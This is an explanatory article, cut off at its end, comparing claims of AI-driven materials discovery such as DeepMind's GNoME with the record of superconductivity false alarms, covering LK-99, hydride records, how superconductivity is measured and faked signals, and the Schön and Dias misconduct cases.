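# Claims of AI-driven materials discovery, judged against the record of superconductivity false alarms

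## What it means to discover a material

Materials discovery is the search for solid substances that nobody has made or described before, and for what those substances can do. For a long time chemists altered known crystals or tried new combinations of elements, then measured the results. Over the past decade or so they have also used computers for part of the search, and since 2023 laboratories and companies have announced hundreds of thousands of AI discoveries. Superconductors, materials that carry electric current with no loss, are often the most hoped-for result. They also have a long record of announcements that failed when other laboratories checked them.

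Two announcements from 2023 show how much the phrase "discover a material" can cover. In July, *The First Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor* (Lee, Kim and Kwon, 2023) presented LK-99, a lead phosphate crystal with copper in place of some of the lead. The paper claimed that LK-99 superconducts at atmospheric pressure up to at least 400 kelvin (127 °C), far above the limit for any accepted superconductor. A second paper, *Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), described four samples of the same compound, including one that partly levitated over a magnet. Other laboratories soon followed the recipe, and *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) attributed the odd readings to an impurity, copper sulphide.

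In November 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk) announced 2.2 million new crystals from GNoME, a machine-learning system at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The company predicted that 380,000 of them were stable. Outside groups had independently made 736 of the crystals. Merchant and Cubuk gave no measured property for any of them.

The Korean team had a physical sample and misinterpreted its behaviour, whereas DeepMind had calculated energies and, for more than 99.9 per cent of the materials on its list, no sample that anyone could measure.

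### Superconductivity and critical temperature

In an ordinary wire, moving electrons scatter off vibrating atoms and defects and lose energy as heat. Below its critical temperature, or Tc, a superconductor has zero electrical resistance and pushes magnetic fields out of its interior (the Meissner effect). Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the first superconductor, mercury, in 1911. Its critical temperature is 4.2 kelvin (K). The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero; water freezes at 273 K, and a comfortable room is at about 295 K.

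In conventional superconductors, the kind that theory explains best, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, which flow without scattering. Lighter atoms vibrate faster, which favours a high critical temperature, so many of the record claims involve hydrogen, the lightest atom. The cuprates, a family of copper oxides, work in some other way that physicists have not agreed on.

Most known superconductors need temperatures close to absolute zero. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, this cooling is complex and costly, which limits them to niches such as MRI scanners and particle accelerators. A material that superconducted at room temperature and ambient pressure would need neither cooling nor compression. Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, lists more efficient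 generators, lossless transmission lines and simpler MRI machines among the possible gains.

A high critical temperature alone would not make all this possible. A practical wire also has to bend, carry a large current and tolerate a strong magnetic field. Researchers have known since 1987 that some cuprates superconduct above 77 K, the boiling point of cheap liquid nitrogen. Most hospital scanners still use niobium–titanium wire in liquid helium, because cuprates are brittle ceramics, while niobium–titanium is a metal that manufacturers can draw into long wires.

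### The records in December 2026

Headline writers often confuse the ambient-pressure record with the high-pressure record. Pressures here are in gigapascals (GPa); one gigapascal is about ten thousand atmospheres.

| Material | Tc | Pressure | Year | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 4.2 K | ambient | 1911 | accepted |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide | 93 K | ambient | 1987 | accepted |
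| Hg1223, a mercury cuprate | 133 K | ambient | 1993 | accepted |
| Hg1223 after a pressure quench | 151 K | ambient | 2026 | current ambient record |
| Lanthanum hydride, LaH10 | about 250 K | about 150–190 GPa | 2019 | widely accepted, with dissenters |
| Lanthanum–scandium hydride, LaSc2H24 | 298 K | 260 GPa | 2025 | claimed by one team |

In *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) raised the ambient-pressure record to 151 K, using the same mercury cuprate that had held it at 133 K for more than thirty years. Squeezing the material between two diamonds lifts its critical temperature above 150 K. To keep some of that gain at ambient pressure, the team cooled the squeezed crystal to 4.2 K and then released the pressure suddenly, which seems to freeze in strain or defects that maintain the higher critical temperature.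 When they released the pressure at 77 K instead, the critical temperature was only 139 K.

The 151 K figure is an onset temperature, the point at which resistance starts to drop steeply, and the drop can be wide. In one quenched sample with an onset of 147 K, resistance did not reach half its starting value until the sample was 19 K colder. The crystals were about a tenth of a millimetre across. Warming one of them to room temperature cut its critical temperature from 147 K to 143 K, so ordinary handling degrades the improved material. Other evidence supports the claim. Several samples gave similar values, and a magnetic measurement on one recovered crystal indicated that most of its volume was superconducting at about 140 K. The team also saw a drop at 172 K in a fifth sample, but failed to reproduce it and did not claim it as the record.

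The highest accepted critical temperature under high pressure is about 250 K, in lanthanum hydride. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) claim to have raised it to 298 K by adding scandium. They report that resistance fell to zero and that a magnetic field lowered the critical temperature, as it should in a superconductor. They have not yet observed the Meissner effect, but the team's leader, Yanming Ma, said in Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* that they would try to detect it directly. Until another laboratory repeats the result, it is best treated as a serious claim rather than a new record.

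Even the 250 K record is disputed. Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Review on zero-resistance phenomena in mixed phases* that a sample containing both metallic and insulating grains can give a false reading of zero resistance, and that hydride samples are mixtures of this kind. They point out that published resistances for LaH10 from a single laboratory range from 0.01 to 2,000 ohms above the transition, a spread much too large for differences in sample size to explain. In *The current status and future development of high-temperature conventional superconductivity* (2024), Mikhail Eremets, whose group was among the first to measure LaH10, calls the evidence for hydride superconductivity robust and reproducible. The mixed-grain explanation accounts only for resistance readings, and experimenters have also reported magnetic evidence for LaH10. That is a good reason to leave the record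 in place, though Yuan and colleagues consider magnetic measurements weak proof too.

### What a stability calculation computes

Density functional theory, or DFT, is the standard approximate method for computing the energy of a crystal from the kinds and positions of its atoms. An exact calculation would have to track how every electron responds to all the others, which is infeasible for almost any real solid. In the 1960s Walter Kohn, working with Pierre Hohenberg and then with Lu Jeu Sham, developed a method based on the fact that the lowest possible energy depends only on the electron density, meaning how much electron charge sits at each point in space. One part of the energy formula has no known exact form, so every practical DFT calculation approximates it. The result normally describes a perfect, endlessly repeating crystal at absolute zero.

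An energy on its own says little about whether a compound will last. What counts is whether the same atoms could reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other compounds. Researchers therefore compute the energy above the hull:

energy above the hull = energy of the compound − energy of the best competing mixture with the same overall composition (both per atom)

Suppose two elements, A and B, have their energies set to zero and form a known compound AB at −0.60 electronvolts per atom, and a program proposes A3B at −0.25. The four atoms of A3B could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of −0.30. A3B therefore lies 0.05 electronvolts per atom above the hull, and it could release that much energy by decomposing into AB and A. A value of zero means that no known alternative has a lower energy.

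The word "known" matters here because each new compound may compete with the others. All 2.2 million GNoME crystals were stable when Merchant and Cubuk compared them with earlier lists. Once the new crystals also competed with one another, 380,000 remained on the hull.

A compound's energy above the hull also doesn't determine whether a chemist can make it. Diamond lies above the hull, since graphite has lower energy, but it lasts for ages because its atoms can't easily rearrange into graphite. A compound can also lie on the hull without anyone finding a reaction that produces it.

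### What X-ray diffraction shows

Chemists use X-ray diffraction (XRD) to identify which crystal is in a sample. X-rays have wavelengths comparable to the distances between atoms, so a crystal scatters them strongly only in certain directions. For layers of atoms a distance *d* apart, strong reflections occur at angles θ that satisfy *n*λ = 2*d* sin θ, where λ is the wavelength and *n* is a whole number. Each crystal structure produces its own set of peaks, so researchers compare the measured peaks with a database or with a pattern calculated from a prediction. The LK-99 team found that the peaks from its first sample matched lead apatite, a known mineral structure, with small shifts that implied a volume 0.48 per cent smaller. The team took the shrinkage as a sign that copper had replaced some of the lead.

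A match like that identifies the main crystalline ingredient, but it can miss a small amount of another substance and does not show whether the sample superconducts.

Light atoms are also hard to locate because they scatter X-rays weakly. Song and colleagues could locate the lanthanum and scandium in their hydride but had to infer the hydrogen. They took the measured volume of one formula unit, subtracted the estimated volumes of the metal atoms, and divided the remainder by the estimated volume of a hydrogen atom. This gave 24.3 hydrogen atoms, close to the 24 in the predicted formula, but the calculation depends on assumed atomic sizes. Sven Friedemann of the University of Bristol, who was not involved in the work, told Physics World that the diffraction data leave some doubt about whether LaSc2H24 is the phase that superconducts.

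### Six stages of evidence

Turning an idea for a compound into a working product takes several separate achievements. LaH10 has come closer to that goal than any other hydride that superconducts near room temperature, but it is still not a working product.

1. Proposed: someone names a formula and usually an arrangement of atoms. Theorists had predicted in 2012 that calcium and hydrogen would form a crystal with cages of hydrogen around the metal atoms. As *Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* (2026) recounts, they then turned to the rare-earth metals and arrived at LaH10.
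2. Computed stable: a calculation finds that the compound should not decompose into its competitors. For LaH10 this holds only at pressures of more than a million atmospheres.
3. Made and identified: experimenters produce a sample and check its structure. For superhydrides such as LaH10 they squeeze the metal and a source of hydrogen between diamonds, heat the mixture with a laser and record its diffraction pattern. Yuan and colleagues object that nearly all published superhydride patterns contain peaks that nobody has identified.
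4. Property measured: someone shows that the sample does what the prediction promised. Resistance in LaH10 vanished at around 250 K, and *Road to Room-Temperature Superconductivity* (2019) also cites magnetic measurements.
5. Independently reproduced: a different laboratory makes its own sample and gets the same result. Two groups found the high critical temperature of LaH10 in 2018 and 2019. Song and colleagues later measured 248 K in the same system, as a test of their equipment before they turned to scandium.
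6. Useful: the material does a job outside the laboratory better or more cheaply than what people already use. LaH10 does not. Samples in such experiments are around a fiftieth of a millimetre across, and they need the diamonds to keep squeezing them.

Niobium–titanium reached the sixth stage without anyone first computing its stability, so the order of the stages is only a guide. Skipping a stage is common, but problems arise when people take evidence for one stage as evidence for a later one.

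The fifth stage also carries more weight when the second laboratory adds a different kind of measurement. Yuan and colleagues saw false zero resistance in about 3 per cent of the samples they made from one mixture of compounds, none of which showed magnetic signs of superconductivity. Another group that made enough samples and tested only their resistance could wrongly confirm that the material was a superconductor.

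Announcements use the word "discovery" for nearly all of these stages. Merchant and Cubuk applied it to all 2.2 million GNoME crystals, including about 1.8 million that had already dropped off the hull and so were proposals, and to the 380,000 that they computed to be stable. Their chart also lists 20,000 "discoveries" by human experimentation, which were crystals that people had made and identified. *Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* opens with the "discovery" of a compound whose key property one team has measured, and *Road to Room-Temperature Superconductivity* refers to the "discovery" of lanthanum superhydrides, which several experiments support.

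Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026) says physicists used machine learning to "discover two new superconductors", but a reader cannot tell from the verb alone which of these things happened. Berkeley Lab (2023), the American national laboratory that hosts the database on which DeepMind trained GNoME, used more exact wording for the same 2.2 million crystals. It wrote that researchers had "produced" the structures and "predict" that 380,000 of them are stable.

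## How superconductivity is measured, and what can imitate it

After making a material, a laboratory still has to show that it superconducts, and each of the several tests for this can come out positive for some other reason. The blog post *Is it an Unidentified Superconducting Object (USO)?* (2017) reproduces part of a 1997 lecture by the chemist Robert Cava about the many false alarms that followed the discovery of the cuprates. Koichi Kitazawa of the University of Tokyo nicknamed them USOs, for "unidentified superconducting objects"; *uso* is also Japanese for "lie". Cava traced most of them to researchers who did not know what a proof of superconductivity requires, or who had contaminated a new compound with traces of a known superconductor. Even experienced chemists made the second mistake. People working on niobium oxides, for instance, kept accidentally making small amounts of niobium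 nitride, which superconducts at about 16 K.

### Electrical resistance

To measure a small resistance, experimenters attach four contacts to the sample. Current enters and leaves through the outer two, and a voltmeter connects to the inner two. Dividing the voltage by the current gives the resistance of the sample between the inner contacts. Almost no current flows through the voltmeter, so the resistance of its wires and contacts hardly affects the measurement.

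The voltage across a superconductor disappears below Tc. No meter can confirm that it is exactly zero, and experiments are usually thought to set only an upper limit on the resistance. Sarangi, Chockalingam and Raghav argue in *Experimental Evidence for Zero DC Resistance of Superconductors* that they have found a way around this. The tightest limits come from starting a current in a closed superconducting loop and waiting for it to decay. *Superconductivity in a-MoGe thin films* (2024) puts the decay time at more than 100,000 years. A four-contact measurement sets a much looser limit, and the resistance of an ordinary metal can fall below it.

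Take a block of copper 1 mm long with a cross-section of 1 square millimetre. Its resistance is its resistivity ρ times its length L, divided by its cross-section A. At room temperature the resistivity of copper is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres, so

R = ρL/A = (1.7 × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻³) / 10⁻⁶ = 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ ohms, or 17 microohms.

Near 110 K the copper's resistivity is about a quarter of that, and the block's resistance is about 4 microohms. A typical laboratory system passes a current of 1 milliamp and can detect voltages down to about 10 nanovolts, which corresponds to 10 microohms. The cold copper produces only 4 nanovolts, so on this instrument it looks the same as a superconductor, and a plot of its resistance against temperature would seem to reach zero as the block cooled.

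A longer, thinner sample solves this problem. A strip of copper ten times as long with a tenth of the cross-section has a hundred times the resistance, around 400 microohms at 110 K, which the same meter would detect easily. It also helps to report an upper limit on resistivity instead of a resistance of "zero", because the limit can be compared with the resistivity of the best-conducting metals. Minkov, Talantsev and colleagues (2026) say in *Addendum*, a defence of the evidence on hydrides, that the resistivity should be zero, or at least orders of magnitude below that of any known metal.

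Hou, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Observation of zero resistance above 100 K in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O*, reported that one small piece of LK-99 reached zero resistance at 110 K. Other pieces of the same sample behaved as semiconductors. The team found no clear Meissner effect and suggested that the superconducting portion might be very small. *Current percolation model for the special resistivity behavior observed in Cu-doped Apatite* (2023) offers a more ordinary explanation for such readings, in which copper and lead form a continuous path through the pellet with a resistance too low for the equipment to resolve. According to Yuan and colleagues, Hou's team later ruled out superconductivity.

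Badly placed contacts can produce a false zero even when the sample's resistance is large. Gu, Yuan and Ren came across this in a niobium selenide compound that contained some grains that were metallic and others that were insulating when cold (*"Zero resistance" when metals mixed with insulators*, 2025). One sample's measured resistance dropped sharply at 72 K and then reached the instrument's detection limit. The contacts looked sound when the team removed the sample, and it gave the same result months later.

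The team then measured the three segments between neighbouring contacts separately. Current was still flowing between the outer contacts through a chain of metallic grains, but the inner contacts touched insulating material. Its resistance had risen so much on cooling that it cut them off from the current, leaving the voltmeter with nothing to measure. In other samples, the leftover reading was positive or even negative, depending on the electrical surroundings. Measuring the resistance between each pair of contacts at low temperature would expose the fault, but a standard four-contact plot does not show these resistances.

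Gu and colleagues suspect the same fault in the hydrides. They also distrust how sharp some hydride transitions are, as little as 0.5 K wide in a material with a Tc of 203 K, because uneven samples normally give broad ones. Mark and Hemley (2024) partly answer this in *On the lineshapes of temperature-dependent transport measurements of superconductors under pressure*. High-pressure laboratories often use alternating current to help separate a tiny signal from noise. In Mark and Hemley's model, electric charge stored between the grains and magnetic effects near Tc can then make a real transition look sharper than it is. Many of these instruments also report the size of the voltage without its sign, so noise around zero turns into a small positive resistance. That would explain some of the positive residual resistance in hydride data, but not the negative values that Yuan and colleagues count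 in six of seven measurements from one LaH10 study.

A third problem is that an impurity can go through its own transition. In many solids the atoms rearrange at a particular temperature, and the resistance can change abruptly. Copper sulphide, the impurity in LK-99, is one of these solids. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9<x<1.1) containing Cu2S*, measured a fall in resistance of more than a thousandfold within about 4 K. A fall that large looks like a drop to zero on a linear scale, but a logarithmic scale shows the resistance that remains.

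Rearrangements of this kind usually happen at a lower temperature on cooling than on warming, whereas a superconductor in no magnetic field switches at the same temperature both ways. Measuring in both directions is therefore a simple way to detect an impurity, though it will not catch everything. The cooling and warming curves of Hou's LK-99 piece coincided perfectly.

### Magnetic susceptibility

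Magnetic tests avoid the problem of contacts because they need no electrical connection to the sample. Experimenters apply a weak magnetic field and measure how strongly it magnetises the sample. The susceptibility is the magnetisation divided by the applied field. A perfect superconductor has a susceptibility of −1 in SI units because it cancels the field throughout its interior.

On this scale, if a sample reads −0.001 and a superconductor causes the whole signal, at most about 0.1 per cent of the sample superconducts, or a tenth of a milligram in 100 milligrams. But the signal may not come from a superconductor at all, because most non-magnetic materials are weakly diamagnetic, meaning that they are slightly repelled by a magnetic field. Bismuth has a susceptibility of about −0.00017, and pyrolytic graphite, a layered form of carbon, reaches about −0.0004 in its most favourable direction.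 Guo, Li and Jia (2023), in *Ferromagnetic half levitation of LK-99-like synthetic samples*, isolated the diamagnetic part of one sample's response and found that, gram for gram, it fell between those of bismuth and pyrolytic graphite. They concluded that it did not come from superconductivity.

Researchers normally measure the magnetisation twice. In zero-field cooling, they cool the sample, switch on a magnetic field, and record the magnetisation as the sample warms. In field cooling, the field is already on as the temperature falls. The second measurement is needed because a metal that merely had zero resistance would also keep the field out in the first. Switching on the field would drive currents in the metal that opposed it, and without resistance those currents would persist. But if the field were already inside the metal when its resistance vanished, the metal would trap it, whereas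 a superconductor would push it out through the Meissner effect.

In practice, defects hold some of the field inside a superconductor, so its field-cooled signal is weaker and the two curves separate below Tc. Papers often present this separation as evidence of superconductivity, but it also occurs in ferromagnets, materials such as iron that can stay magnetised on their own, and in spin glasses, in which the magnetic atoms freeze in random directions. *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) traces low-temperature anomalies in LK-99-type samples to glassy freezing in another copper sulphide. The sign of the reading is a better guide than the separation, because a superconductor's zero-field-cooled value should be strongly negative.

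A small negative reading can also mislead. One of the flakes that Guo and colleagues tested gave a negative reading in a weak field. After exposure to a strong field, it gave a positive reading, which became negative again when they turned the flake 180 degrees. A superconductor would have given a negative reading in both orientations, so the flake was most likely a weak permanent magnet that sometimes happened to point against the applied field.

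Even a large negative magnetic susceptibility does not prove that the whole sample is superconducting. Shielding currents run around the outside of a sample, so a superconducting skin can make a non-superconducting core appear to superconduct as well. *Universal linear relations between susceptibility and Tc in cuprates* avoids zero-field cooling for this reason.

Experimenters also have to correct for the sample's shape, because field lines crowd around the rim of a thin disc and strengthen its magnetic response. *Nearly twofold overestimation of the superconducting volume fraction in pressurized Ruddlesden-Popper nickelates* (2026) shows how this correction can go wrong for nickelates, nickel oxides that in some cases superconduct under pressure. In its example, a crystal disc is 22 micrometres thick, but only a layer of 11 micrometres superconducts. A thin disc's response depends mostly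 on its width, so the layer responds almost as strongly as a fully superconducting disc would, and the formula that the nickelate team used gives a superconducting fraction of nearly 100 per cent instead of 50. In a related dispute over another nickelate, *Reply to "Threefold error in the reported zero-field cooled magnetic moment"* (2026) defends the formula on the grounds that the field inside a crystal depends on how much of it superconducts. That reasoning suits a superconductor spread evenly through the crystal better than one concentrated in a layer, and a measurement of total magnetisation can't distinguish the two. The dispute is about how much of the crystal superconducts, and neither side's calculation would make a non-superconductor look like a superconductor.

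### Background subtraction

A high-pressure sample sits inside a much larger steel or alloy cell, and the magnetometer records both together. To isolate the sample's signal, researchers estimate the signal from everything else and subtract it. Often they measure above the supposed Tc and assume that the background stays the same, or changes smoothly, at lower temperatures. If that assumption is wrong, the error ends up in the published curve, where a slight bend in the background can look like a transition. Gu and colleagues say that with enough measurements, some selection and a subtraction, one can get almost any curve one wants.

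The choice of background can greatly affect the measured superconducting share. *Identification of superconductivity in bilayer nickelate La3Ni2O7 under high pressure* reports a share of 14 per cent for one crystal at 67 K with zero-field cooling and 12 per cent with field cooling. At lower temperatures the background was unknown, so the team used the field-cooled curve as the background and obtained 41 per cent for the same run. The two methods are not directly comparable, because colder samples can be expected to superconduct more completely, and the team points out that its choice would understate the true share. Still, a reader who sees only the 41 per cent figure can't tell how much it depends on the choice of background.

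There has been a sharper argument over sulphur hydride, H3S, which has a reported Tc of 203 K. *Are hydrides under high-pressure–high-temperature superconductors?* compares a published magnetic transition with the raw data behind it. The raw curve has only a kink, at exactly the temperature where the experimenters changed the spacing of their measurements. Critics think the transition is an artefact. In Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), *Reply*, the experimenters denied any connection between the kink and the change in spacing. Critics also objected to the background subtraction in a 2020 superconductivity paper from Ranga Dias's group at the University of Rochester, and *Nature* later retracted the paper.

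Background subtraction is often unavoidable and doesn't imply dishonesty. Publishing the raw data and reducing the background both help, and Minkov and colleagues describe doing both for H3S and LaH10. In an earlier H3S experiment, their cell contained traces of magnetic metal, along with wires and solder for resistance measurements, so they had to subtract a background recorded at 210 K. For the later work, they etched the cells thoroughly and did without the automatic subtraction. They also accept that they should have explained from the start how they smoothed some noisy data.

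### Heat capacity

Heat capacity is the amount of heat that a sample needs to warm by one degree. Experimenters usually give the sample a small pulse of heat and measure how far its temperature rises. When a material becomes superconducting, the heat capacity of its electrons jumps, in the standard theory by 1.43 times its normal value. At lower temperatures the electrons' heat capacity shrinks exponentially, as *Transition Edge Sensors* (2024) describes.

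This test is useful because the whole sample contributes to the result. A thin superconducting thread can carry all the current and bring the resistance to zero, but it adds almost nothing to the heat capacity. A jump in heat capacity of the right size is therefore good evidence that most of the material superconducts.

The heat capacity test works less well for the materials that people would most like to confirm as superconductors. At high temperatures, vibrating atoms hold far more heat than electrons do, so the jump is small compared with the total signal. In a diamond cell, the sample is also tiny compared with the diamonds around it. Other transitions absorb heat too. *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) notes that the transition in copper sulphide shows up in both heat capacity and resistance. A single impurity could therefore imitate superconductivity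 in both tests. The size and shape of the signal help to distinguish a superconducting transition from other kinds, as does checking whether a magnetic field shifts it.

### Changing the field and the current

A magnetic field works against superconductivity, so if researchers repeat a resistance measurement in increasingly strong fields, the transition should move steadily to lower temperatures and eventually disappear. A large enough current also destroys the zero resistance. Both checks are fairly easy to add to an existing experiment and are good at ruling claims out. *Absence of near-ambient superconductivity in LuH2±xNy* applied the field test to a lutetium hydride containing nitrogen, the subject of a later claim by Dias's group. The resistance changed irregularly with the field, and the curve did not shift to lower temperatures. *Origin of the near-room temperature resistance transition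 in lutetium* reproduced a sudden change near 250 K in similar material, but found neither zero resistance nor suppression by a field. It attributes the change to a metal turning into a semiconductor or insulator.

Passing the field test proves much less. The false transition that Gu and colleagues found also moved in fields of up to 16 tesla, because the resistance of the grains depends on the field. It moved in different directions in different samples, and curves taken at different fields crossed. The transition in Hou's LK-99 sample moved as a superconductor's should up to 5 tesla, but moved the opposite way above 7. Irregular shifts like these should count against a claim, but a regular shift doesn't prove superconductivity. Yuan and colleagues cite a manganese oxide film containing some iridium, whose transition at 123 K moved steadily down as the field increased. Four years later,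 nobody had validated it as a superconductor.

### Flux pinning and levitation

Many superconductors, including the cuprates and the hydrides, let a strong magnetic field in, but only as thin threads of flux. Defects in the crystal can hold these threads in place, which physicists call flux pinning. Pinning lets a cooled cuprate disc hover at a fixed height over a magnet, or hang underneath it, because moving the disc would mean dragging the threads past the defects.

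Researchers can also measure the effect of pinning by applying a field, switching it off, and looking for a field that the sample has kept. Science News' *Superconductor research surges forward despite controversy over stunning claims* reports that Eremets and colleagues found trapped fields in both sulphur and lanthanum hydrides. The method suits small samples because the cell adds very little to the signal once the field is off. Researchers can also sweep the field up and down and see whether the magnetisation lags behind, tracing a loop. Minkov and colleagues found such loops in H3S at 100 K and 160 K but not at 200 K, and in LaH10 at 80 K and 140 K but not at 240 K.

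Like a superconductor, a ferromagnet keeps some magnetism after the field is removed and traces hysteresis loops, so neither observation is enough to identify a superconductor without more detail. In a superconductor, the magnetisation initially opposes the field, and the loops should disappear at the temperature where resistance returns.

Levitation is easier to film but harder to interpret, because some materials levitate without being superconductors. A thin plate of pyrolytic graphite, for example, will float above a strong magnet at room temperature. Partial levitation, in which one edge of a flake stays on the table, is weaker evidence still. A flat ferromagnetic flake has the least energy when its long side lines up with the field, so it stands up over the pole of a magnet, where the field points upwards. The magnet twists the flake but attracts it rather than lifting it. Guo and colleagues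 showed this attraction by moving a magnet under a sheet of waxed paper, which made the upright flake follow in little jumps. *Investigation into the nature behind the interesting half levitation behavior* (2023), another study prompted by the LK-99 videos, reports that ferromagnetic and diamagnetic pieces can both half-levitate.

### Why several tests on one sample count for more

A graph of falling resistance and a video of a tilting flake are weaker evidence together than they may seem, because both faults are common in badly mixed ceramics with several ingredients. One ingredient can cause the drop and another the tilt. Suppose that three ceramic samples in a hundred give a false zero resistance and three in a hundred contain a flake that stands up over a magnet. If those faults were unrelated, fewer than one sample in a thousand would show both, but poor mixing makes both more likely,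 so the true number would be higher. Selection weakens the evidence further, because a video shows the flake that worked. Guo and colleagues got only one or two flakes to stand up, and their larger pieces did not move at all. The graph and the video may not even come from the same piece.

It is much harder for one fault to pass a whole set of tests.

| Cause of a false signal | What it can imitate | What it does not produce |
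|---|---|---|
| Voltage contacts cut off from the current | Zero resistance, sometimes moving with field | A magnetic or heat-capacity signal |
| A path of ordinary metal | Resistance below the meter's limit | Susceptibility near −1 |
| An impurity with its own transition | A sudden drop in resistance, a heat-capacity peak | Truly zero resistance, trapped currents |
| Ferromagnetic grains | Separated cooling curves, loops, a tilting flake | Zero resistance, a strongly negative susceptibility |
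| A poor background subtraction | A magnetic transition | The same transition in the raw data |

If one sample loses its resistance, expels a magnetic field and shows a jump in heat capacity at the same temperature, and that temperature falls for all three signals as the field increases, a false alarm would require several unrelated faults to produce signals at the same temperature. The tests should use the same piece of material, because otherwise each signal could come from a different ingredient. Peter Hirschfeld, a theoretical physicist at the University of Florida, suggested to Science News that claimants should show a dramatic drop in resistivity, a Tc that falls in a magnetic field and several other measurements, with confirmation by independent groups.

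Hydride samples are difficult to test, and physicists disagree about whether they superconduct. In *Hydride superconductivity* (2024), Boebinger, Chubukov and thirteen colleagues examined key papers and concluded that the effect is real. Gu and colleagues reject that conclusion, but Boebinger's group has the better case because the magnetic loops vanish on warming. The critics do have a point about combining tests. The wires needed to measure resistance add to the magnetic background, so the cleanest magnetic data and the cleanest resistance data tend to come from different cells.

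Sometimes a sample does not last long enough for a second test. *Possible high-Tc superconductivity at 45 K in the Ge-doped cluster Mott insulator* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible superconductor in the same family of niobium compounds. Members of the same team reported it six days before they posted their warning about false zeros. They had tested hundreds of samples, and in a single batch the resistance started to fall at up to 45 K and reached zero near 25 K. These samples became insulators after several days in storage, before anyone had obtained magnetic evidence. X-rays then revealed some of the same metallic impurity that carries the current in the false cases. The team believes that this batch did superconduct, and calls magnetic confirmation essential.

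## Other claims of room-temperature superconductivity

A published resistance curve that drops to zero may come from a superconductor, an honest mistake such as a contact cut off from the current, or deliberately altered numbers. Outsiders usually need the raw data to tell which. Claims of superconductivity at surprisingly high temperatures since the 1980s have included all three, and others have faded without anyone establishing what happened.

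### Findings of misconduct

The best-documented case of fraud in the field is that of Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, though he never claimed a room-temperature superconductor. In 2001 he reported superconductivity in the plastic polythiophene and, at 117 K, in crystals based on carbon-60 molecules. At the time, only the cuprates were known to superconduct at higher temperatures. According to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*, managers heard of problems with his work that autumn and blamed sloppiness and poor record-keeping. The following spring they learned that figures in his papers looked alike, and they set up an inquiry under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University.

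*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. The committee found six of the others troubling but lacked compelling evidence of misconduct, and the remaining two had no clear connection to a publication. Some allegations were that the same data had been used to represent different materials. Others were that results were too precise for a real experiment or conflicted with known physics.

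The committee could not inspect the raw data, because Schön had deleted nearly all of it, reportedly for lack of memory on an old computer. It could not test his devices either, since none still worked. The equipment used in many key experiments no longer performed as he had reported, so he could have blamed it for any failed replication. But electronic drafts of his papers still contained the processed numbers behind the graphs, which the committee could compare exactly. In the polythiophene work, identical curves appeared several times in a single figure. Schön agreed that these data were invalid but could not explain how they had arisen. In other cases he admitted substituting curves or using mathematical functions in place of measurements, and said he had done so to show more convincingly what he had really observed.

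The committee cleared all his co-authors of misconduct, although none had witnessed any of the most significant results. Schön disagreed with many of the findings but apologised for his "errors", Times Higher Education reported. Bell Labs dismissed him immediately. *Science* retracted eight of his papers in October 2002, and the University of Konstanz revoked his doctorate in 2004, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

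Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester twice claimed room-temperature superconductivity. In October 2020 his group reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen superconducts at 288 K under 267 GPa. In March 2023 the group reported that a lutetium hydride containing nitrogen had a Tc of 294 K at only 1 GPa, a pressure many laboratories can reach.

Jorge Hirsch, a theorist at the University of California, San Diego, was the first to question the 2020 data, concentrating on the magnetic susceptibility. When the raw data became available, Hirsch and van der Marel (2022) compared them with the published curves and concluded that the two were incompatible. *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper the same year. Dias and his co-author Ashkan Salamat, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, denied misconduct.

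James Hamlin of the University of Florida had discovered that Dias's 2013 doctoral thesis copied passages from his own. While investigating this, he noticed that data in a 2021 paper by Dias and colleagues resembled data in Dias's thesis, although the two were supposed to describe different materials. *Physical Review Letters*, which had published the paper, commissioned four independent referees, who found the evidence of fabrication or falsification convincing. Every author except Dias agreed to a retraction. Dias stood by the data and said that colleagues had accidentally introduced errors into some charts with the drawing program Adobe Illustrator. One referee called this response inadequate and said that nobody had mentioned Illustrator in the correspondence the referees had seen.

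*Nature* retracted the lutetium paper in November 2023, eight months after publishing it. Eight of its eleven authors had asked for the retraction and alleged that Dias had misrepresented data, which he denied. Rochester's early inquiries had found no evidence of misconduct, but in 2024 a longer investigation led by outside experts concluded that Dias had repeatedly falsified and fabricated data and had plagiarised material in a grant application. By November 2024 he no longer worked at the university.

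A finding of misconduct does not settle whether a compound superconducts. Other laboratories settled that question for the lutetium hydride by making similar material and finding neither zero resistance nor a transition that behaved as a superconductor's should in a magnetic field. One outside group, at the University of Illinois Chicago, did report sharp drops in resistance, but it was testing a sample from Rochester. Retesting a sample with different instruments can catch a measuring error, but it can't show that anyone else can make the material.

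### Claims that nobody has settled

In July 2018, Dev Kumar Thapa and Anshu Pandey of the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore reported superconductivity in tiny silver particles embedded in gold. Neither metal is known to superconduct by itself. The four samples had apparent critical temperatures from 145 K to above 400 K.

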